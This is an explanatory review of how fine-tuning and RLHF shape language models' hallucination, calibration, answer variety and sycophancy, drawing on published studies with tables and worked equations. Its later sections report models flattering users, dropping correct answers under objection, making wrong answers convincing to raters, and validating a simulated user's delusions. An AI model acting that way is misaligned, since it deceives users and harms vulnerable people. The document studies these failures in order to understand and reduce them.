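Ordinary instruction data does less damage than datasets in which half the facts are unknown to the model. After a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, its score on a test of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, it scored 85.2%, and an automatic judge rated its replies slightly higher than those from ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

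### Preferring and rewarding factual replies

Preference optimisation can target false claims if the pairs rank replies by accuracy. A developer samples several replies from the model, checks their claims, and trains the model to prefer the more accurate ones. Atmakuru and Goyal conclude from earlier work that the replies should come from the model itself. If a stronger model writes the preferred reply, as often happened in Olmo 3's training, that reply may contain facts that the model being trained doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that DPO could then have the same harmful effect as SFT, but they did not test this.

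The rewards used in reinforcement learning can also affect whether a model guesses. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, the model also lost 3 points for declining to answer, so guessing could never score worse than declining, and the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. In the other version, declining scored 0, so guessing had the better expected score only when the guess had more than a 60% chance of being right. That model increasingly declined unfamiliar questions.

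Such a reward can't teach a model to say "I don't know" if the model never says so during training. Goldberg therefore suggested starting with some SFT examples of declining to answer, but warned that the model might then learn to decline too often.

Long replies rarely have an answer key, so a reward model has to judge the claims, and it may lack the information to check them. A further problem, which Schulman noted according to The Decoder, was that the type of reward model OpenAI used in 2023 predicted which of two replies was better but not how much more correct that reply was.

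Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by overrating false claims than by underrating true ones, because training pushes the chat model to write more of the overrated claims. They compared two reward models built on Llama 2 7B, both trained with labels from an automatic fact-checker. The first was trained on replies by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, and tended to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The second was trained on replies by Llama 2 itself, whose claims about unfamiliar topics are mostly false, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

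| Share of facts that were true | SFT | RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's replies | RL, reward model trained on Llama 2's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning models wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one with the more cautious reward model wrote far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. The cautious model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which got the format wrong but invented much less. Each model was trained for a single writing task, so the experiment doesn't show what drawbacks such caution would have in a general chat model.

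These rewards apply to the text a user sees. To stop a model from memorising false statements in its reasoning, developers would have to check the reasoning as well, and fact-checking every sentence of a long chain is expensive. It is also unclear how to score a false statement that the model later retracts. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that penalising it might make the model less likely to try out ideas and abandon the wrong ones, which is part of why reasoning works in mathematics.

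## What does fine-tuning do to a model's confidence and to the variety of its answers?

Fine-tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If a question has one right answer and the model favours a wrong one, it may give that wrong answer almost every time after fine-tuning. Users also keep getting the same few answers to questions that have many good ones. The preference optimisation objective produces both effects, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can produce them in a different way.

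### The exact solution to the RLHF objective

With r for the reward and p₀ for the reference model, the exact solution to the RLHF objective is

p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* gives the maximum.

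Suppose the reference model gives one answer with a probability of 60% and another with 40%, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.25. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e⁴, or about 82, so its probability rises to about 99% and the other answer's falls to about 1%. If β were 1, the first answer's probability would rise only to about 80%.

When the reward gap is 1, raters prefer the first answer only 73% of the time. They choose the second more than a quarter of the time, but the model now almost never gives it.

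*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty leaves every answer some probability, and presents this as protection against collapse. The protection can be very weak. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, which they call a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely answers 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

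Sharpening also happens when the grader knows which answers are right. Suppose the first answer is right on 60% of similar questions and the second on 40%, and the model can't tell these questions apart. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β at 0.05, this gap of 0.2 makes the exponent 4 again, and the model gives the first answer 99% of the time.

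If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the other has a 40% chance, always choosing the first gets 60% of the questions right, while sampling in those proportions gets only 52%. Putting 99% probability on the first answer therefore raises the model's score, but the 99% no longer indicates how likely that answer is to be right. Reinforcement learning has changed the token probability from a forecast of what an author would write, as learned in pretraining, to a description of what the model will choose.

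### Confident errors in five pairs of models

OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 made the loss of calibration after fine-tuning well known. On a set of exam questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the fine-tuned model's confidence matched less well. The 2024 review *RLHF Deciphered* describes the same general pattern.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open base models and their fine-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each model's most probable answer, and counted an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The shares in the fourth column are calculated from the reported counts. Each cell gives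 the base model's result first.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
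| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After fine-tuning, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the models were confident two to four times as often, including when they were right. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose three- to tenfold.

Lower accuracy explains little of the increase, since wrong answers of all kinds rose by only 15% to 24%. Accuracy may not have fallen at all. According to an appendix to the same paper, fine-tuning improved it, for example from 32.1% to 42.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA.

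The counts also differ between parts of the paper. Qwen3 8B has 35 times as many confident errors after fine-tuning in the main comparison, but only 10 times as many in another test on the same questions. Confident errors increase throughout, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Faulty scoring is unlikely to have caused the increase, because two people checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

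### The chat format

Huang and colleagues also gave three fine-tuned models a bare question followed by "A:", to test whether the models were overconfident only when the prompt had the usual chat format.

| Confident errors | Base model | Fine-tuned, chat format | Fine-tuned, bare prompt | Bare prompt compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
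| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. But dropping the chat format removed 47% of Mistral's confident errors, 59% of Qwen's and 83% of Llama's, so the format seems to matter about as much. The comparison isn't exact, because the base models' prompt also included an instruction and two solved examples. The models also learned how to respond to the chat format during fine-tuning, so the format's effect is partly due to that training.

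### Confident errors after each stage

Huang and colleagues also tested the checkpoints of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Answers stayed about three tokens long at every checkpoint, so length hardly affects the comparison. The last column is again calculated from the other figures.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
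| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

SFT caused the largest relative increase in errors, and DPO added the most errors. The model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer fell at every stage, from the equivalent of an even choice among about 38 tokens in the base model to one among about 7 at the end.

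The exact solution to the RLHF objective can't explain the effects of SFT, because SFT involves no reward. SFT may teach the model to imitate the confidence of well-informed writers.

Huang and colleagues point out that the DPO loss on a pair of replies keeps falling as the gap between the two widens, however wide it already is. Even if the model lacks the information to identify the true reply, they argue, training can still widen the gap by making the model's predictions more extreme.

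They tested this by training Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs. The model started with 1,615 confident errors and had 1,630 after one pass through the pairs. After eight passes it had 2,409, and its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. They also tested a modified loss that stops rewarding a wider gap beyond a ceiling, which is lower for prompts where the reference model is uncertain. With this loss, the model had 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

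After one pass, however, the ceiling removed only 2.4% of the confident errors, because few gaps had reached it. The modified loss therefore protects against prolonged training but does much less to reduce overconfidence in a model that has already gone through ordinary fine-tuning.

### What token probability measures

The geometric mean of the token probabilities can overstate a model's confidence in a name. Most of the uncertainty is usually in the first token, which nearly determines the rest. If a name has four tokens, with a probability of 81% for the first and nearly 100% for the others, the geometric mean is about 95%.

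It can also understate confidence in a full sentence, where many words could be replaced without changing the answer. A Mistral model whose answers grew from about 3 tokens to about 11 after SFT had only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold for a confident error to 0.80, the SFT model had more than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

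Semantic entropy avoids some of these problems by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of words. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. In base models, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 78% of the time. In the fine-tuned models, this fell to 51%, about chance. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to questions with confident errors, 68% of the errors kept coming back.

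The 51% figure may make semantic entropy look worse than it is. That figure is close to the appendix's results for a similar method on answers chosen for their high confidence, and repeated samples of such answers can't vary much. The test also measures how well semantic entropy detects errors rather than calibration.

Some information about accuracy survives fine-tuning. A simple classifier that read Mistral's internal activations separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones about as well after ten passes of DPO as in the base model. Instructing Qwen3 8B to say "I do not know" when unsure eliminated about 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers.

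### Rewards for stated confidence

Users see a model's words, not its token probabilities. A model could give the reply "It was probably Maxwell, but I'm not sure" a 99% probability, and the reply would still express doubt. Developers can therefore leave the token probabilities sharp and train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) is an example of this approach.

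The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, shows how such a reward could work. Suppose the model states a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. If the answer is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 99% earns 0.21.

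If an answer has probability p of being right, a model that states p as its confidence earns p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0%. An abstention reward trains the model when to abstain, while this reward also trains it to state its confidence when it does answer.

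### Variety in Olmo 3

Fine-tuning sharpens a model's output distribution, which makes the model more confident in its errors and also makes its good answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduces variety both among replies to the same prompt and across replies to different prompts. Later researchers have attributed the loss of variety to different training stages, depending on the task.

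In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and removed any reasoning that came before the final answer. They measured variety by using a separate network to convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between these lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

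| | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in SFT. Its example replies came from two similar models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that imitates two similar teachers will learn a narrow range of answers. Instruct SFT started from the narrowed Think checkpoint but used replies from more sources, and it recovered some of the variety. DPO then removed much of that gain.

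Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the timing of the loss to the training data. But the two SFT sets differ in other ways besides the number of teachers, and nobody varied that number alone.

RL-Zero seems to contradict the exact solution to the RLHF objective. It had no KL penalty (β = 0), so the optimal policy would give only answers with the highest reward, yet RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety. One reason is that training stopped far from the optimum. RL-Zero models still answered only 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt.

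The other reason is that all correct answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other at any β above zero. If one correct proof was 15 times as likely as another before training, it remains 15 times as likely in the exact solution. A reward model rarely gives two good poems the same score, so training usually makes the higher-scoring poem more likely relative to the other.

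### Which narrowing is intended?

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which developers want to eliminate, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on tests of instructions with checkable constraints, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

Even an unintended loss of variety can be worth accepting. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. However, Think's first answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model.

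The drawback is easier to see when a user can try several answers and keep one that works. On the programming test HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct solved 98.2%.

In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct stories, while each fine-tuned model's were equivalent to about 2.6. An automatic judge still preferred the fine-tuned models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. A user who wants one story is better off with a fine-tuned model, but thousands of users who send it the same request may get very similar stories.

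On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions about values, Think lost 78% of the variety in its answers. This loss could be the most harmful, since people legitimately disagree on such questions. But the measure doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared, and Think's replies still often contradicted each other.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warned that similar replies from language models could threaten human creativity in the long term. In its main example, the replies to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these replies with several methods in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found that no method supported the two clusters.

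Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to one question share a subject, so this comparison exaggerates the similarity. Some of the effect remained under a stricter test, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. The objection doesn't apply to the Olmo 3 results, which come from comparing base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts.

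### Restoring the rest

Raters may contribute to the narrowing by preferring familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a cause of lost variety that lies in the preference data. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the reward includes a small bonus of α ln p₀ for typical text. The exact solution then becomes

p*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

If the reference model tells one joke 60% of the time and the other 40%, and α is 0.5, raters prefer the more typical joke only 55% of the time. After fine-tuning, the model tells that joke 77% of the time if β is 0.25 and 99% if β is 0.05.

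GX-Chen and colleagues correct for this by changing the rewards. Their method takes all replies whose reward is above a threshold and finds the one that the reference model considers most probable, z. Every other good reply y then gets the reward of z plus a bonus:

β ln [p₀(z) / p₀(y)]

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference. If both answers in the 60/40 example were good enough, the second would get a bonus of about 0.10, and the exact solution would give each a probability of 50%. They report better answers and more variety in language models and in models that design chemical compounds. But the method relies on the grader, so a false answer that the grader scores above the threshold would become as common as a true one.

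Other researchers want to change how training compares the model with its target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attribute the narrowing to KL(p ‖ p*), which penalises a model only lightly for missing some good answers. Swapping the order to KL(p* ‖ p) penalises this heavily but can leave more probability on bad answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match p* with either version, and that p* is often narrow itself. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't match its target, in which case a small β favours whichever reachable policy is right most often, however narrow it is. A model could lose variety for both reasons.

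Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A request for five jokes about coffee can produce jokes that the model would almost never tell if asked for only one.

The stated probabilities may not be the reason the method helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method's original prompt with a plain request for all the answers the model can think of. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 78% with the original prompt. An 8B Llama model covered 92% and 89%, respectively.

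Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off Think's reasoning didn't make its answers more varied. They conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone, but this experiment tested only one such change. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased measured variety, which suggests that fine-tuned models can still produce many of the answers they rarely give.

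## Which failures does training on approval create?

Training on approval can teach a model to flatter users, give up right answers when users object, and make wrong answers sound convincing. It rewards replies that people like when they read them, which may differ from the replies they would choose after checking the facts. One fairly harmless result is that the model's answers become less varied, because raters prefer typical text. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, can do more damage. But some sycophancy appears before any training on feedback, so approval can't be its only cause.

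### How optimisation widens the gap

A reward model can mispredict raters' preferences because it learned from a limited number of comparisons. Even a model that predicts them perfectly can reward a bad reply if the raters missed an error or liked being agreed with. Collecting more comparisons reduces the prediction errors but doesn't correct the raters' mistakes.

Training a chat model to maximise a reward model's score favours replies whose quality the reward model overestimates. Suppose the score is a reply's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. A reply that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1, and a reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, so the expected overestimate doubles from 1 to 2.

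In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that quality can fall even as a reward model's score rises. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a GPT-3 model against them. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose and then declined.

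If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality follows

- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning
- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under these formulas, reinforcement learning loses all its gains when d reaches about 2.7 times its best value, and best-of-n loses them at twice its best value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

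Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. A KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would, since it did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

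Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a set of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality between replies, and p is the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt. Increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data by about 38% if p is 1, and by about 80% if p is 0.01. Allowing more divergence than the data support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

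Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model in place of human raters. These studies therefore measure how optimisation exploits the reward model's errors in predicting human ratings. Sycophancy could arise even without such errors if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

### Is sycophancy there before feedback?

Early studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions stated by the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A later rerun of one of their tests, this time on OpenAI's base models, found little or no sycophancy.

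In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined human preferences as a possible cause of sycophancy. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs. The reward model in the study rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement with the user.

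*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the finding further by showing that, in three preference datasets, the preferred replies validated the user only slightly more on average, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters who prefer appropriate agreement to a needless objection are not rewarding sycophancy.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from three open models. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a right answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the second measured how often it agreed with the user's opinions. The third scored replies to personal questions on whether they validated the user, avoided direct advice and accepted the user's framing. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies.

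| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals: Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
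| Personal advice: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice: Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after SFT, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning stage. That stage includes open-ended chat graded by Qwen3 32B, so one possible cause is that the judge model gives higher grades to answers that agree with the user.

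Approval could still have influenced the SFT models indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that stronger models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data. A model that imitates their replies can learn their sycophancy without preference training of its own.

Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of DPO in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). On their test, Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training only on pairs with one reply from a large Qwen model and one from a tiny Qwen model raised the rate more than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. No rater had chosen between the two Qwen replies, so DPO can evidently increase sycophancy even when nobody has rewarded it. The contrast between the replies may instead pass on the larger model's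 habits.

### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, a user, a professor or a stranger suggested an answer before the model gave its own. In others, the user objected after the model had answered.

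For the suggestions, the researchers measured the model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one. A suggestion's push is how much it reduces that lead. A push of 2 makes a model with a lead of 1 switch to the suggested answer, while a model with a lead of 5 keeps its own, even though the suggestion moved both equally.

Base models already responded more to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. The researchers picked ten comparisons between suggestions and checked them in five pairs of base and released models on four datasets. The direction was the same before and after fine-tuning in 196 of the 200 cases. Merely mentioning that an option was on the list had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of that effect had little to do with trust.

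Fine-tuning made the models' leads 2 to 20 times as large, so they switched answers less often after a suggestion. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the fine-tuned models gave in more often than their base models did. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and 6% to 52% of those they were most certain of. When the user instead named another answer, the fine-tuned models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

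Tülu 3 gave in to objections offered without reasons most often after SFT, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. Much of this behaviour seems to come from learning to converse, and preference training can then increase or reduce it.

Yang and colleagues' base models often gave in to rebuttals, but those rebuttals, unlike the bare objection, included reasons and citations. Yao and colleagues also looked only at which letter the model chose and did not test models that reason before answering.

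### How RLHF amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show when optimisation increases a tendency that the reference model already has. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. The model's replies either agree with it or correct it. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

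where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. As before, r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

Suppose the model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and β is 0.1. Agreement rises to 65% if every agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher than every correction, and falls to 3% if every agreeing reply scores 0.2 lower. A model that never agreed with the belief before training still wouldn't afterwards, because training would have no agreeing replies to amplify.

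Training can increase agreement even when agreeing replies score lower on average, if a few of them score very high. Suppose a tenth of the agreeing replies score 1 and the rest score 0, while every correction scores 0.3. With β at 1, agreement falls from 20% to 18%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96%, because stronger optimisation favours the few best-scoring replies. A developer who checked only average scores would not expect this rise.

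To test how often public reward models favour agreement, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which the user suggests something false. The reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

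Training with the same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on one question and reduce it on another. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty of β ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing replies wherever m₁ is larger. In the example where agreement rose to 65%, the penalty is 0.2 and keeps the rate at 20%. The penalty prevents RLHF from adding sycophancy but does not remove any that came from earlier training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. The researchers have not tested this exact correction in training.

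They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person may share the misconception in it. Feedback buttons in a chat product collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

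The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares versions with and without the new reward, so how much it contributed is unknown.

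OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it relied on the kind of approval that the update had added to training. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

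Afterwards, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and, according to its first account, to change how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Convincing wrong answers

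Even raters who aren't looking for agreement can reward a wrong answer if they don't notice the error. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators but did not make the model more accurate.

Training on approval can appear to improve a model without making it more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If training teaches the model to write wrong answers that evaluators approve 60% of the time, overall approval rises to 75%, but half the answers are still wrong. Training reinforces the wrong answers that evaluators miss, so this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

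The newer work on reward optimisation fits this account but doesn't confirm the result. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, and Shapira and colleagues measured agreement with the user, not how persuasive the answers were. In a direct replication, people would judge answers from before and after RLHF, and the researchers would know the correct answers but hide them from the judges.

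### One conversation, five models

A long conversation gives a model more of the user's beliefs to accept, and more of its own earlier replies to build on. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models handle such conversations. In a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers then gave each model the transcript as though that model had written the chatbot's side.

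Each model answered 12 test messages with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. It answered four more only after the full history. In one message, Lee considers stopping his psychiatric medication. Human coders rated each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging the delusion or suggesting help. They did not know which model had written each reply.

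| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; high risk from the start |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

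This test used the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update. Given the full conversation history, GPT-4o told Lee that the "glitches" he saw were real. The two safer models treated that history as a sign that he needed help, and often apologised for the earlier replies attributed to them.

Post-training probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5.2 rejected a delusion that an earlier GPT-5 had helped to build, and between the two versions OpenAI had worked on how its models handle mental health. Grok and Gemini reasoned before replying and the two safer models did not, so reasoning doesn't explain the result. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that training a model on broad values produces a steadier character than training it on a list of forbidden behaviours. This is conjecture, because the models also differ in pretraining and size. The researchers collected only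 one reply for almost every combination of model, history and message, although a few repeats gave similar results.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate users, modelled on people who had posted on Reddit about delusion-like experiences. The simulated users' language became more delusional over 34 turns with a chatbot. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot's replies took into account an automatic estimate of how delusional the conversation had become. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show what would happen to real people.

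### Does better feedback cure these failures or hide them?

The argument that RLHF can cure sycophancy is that the same optimisation that increases it when agreement scores higher reduces it when corrections score higher. In GPT-4o, OpenAI's main reward had been restraining sycophancy until new reward signals weakened its influence. Some released models also respond sensibly to disagreement. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 2.5 Instruct changed nearly all of its least certain answers when the user named another option, but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. If raters have the time and information to recognise a false reply, nothing in the RLHF objective prevents them from training a model to correct the user.

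*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes too general a claim when it argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. It reasons that people perceive agreement as a sign of quality, and that a choice between two replies can't separate the two. But Sharma and colleagues' reward model favoured truthful replies as well as agreeable ones, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections higher on most prompts. The argument is much stronger for questions on which raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, because more ratings from the same people would make the reward model better at predicting their mistakes.

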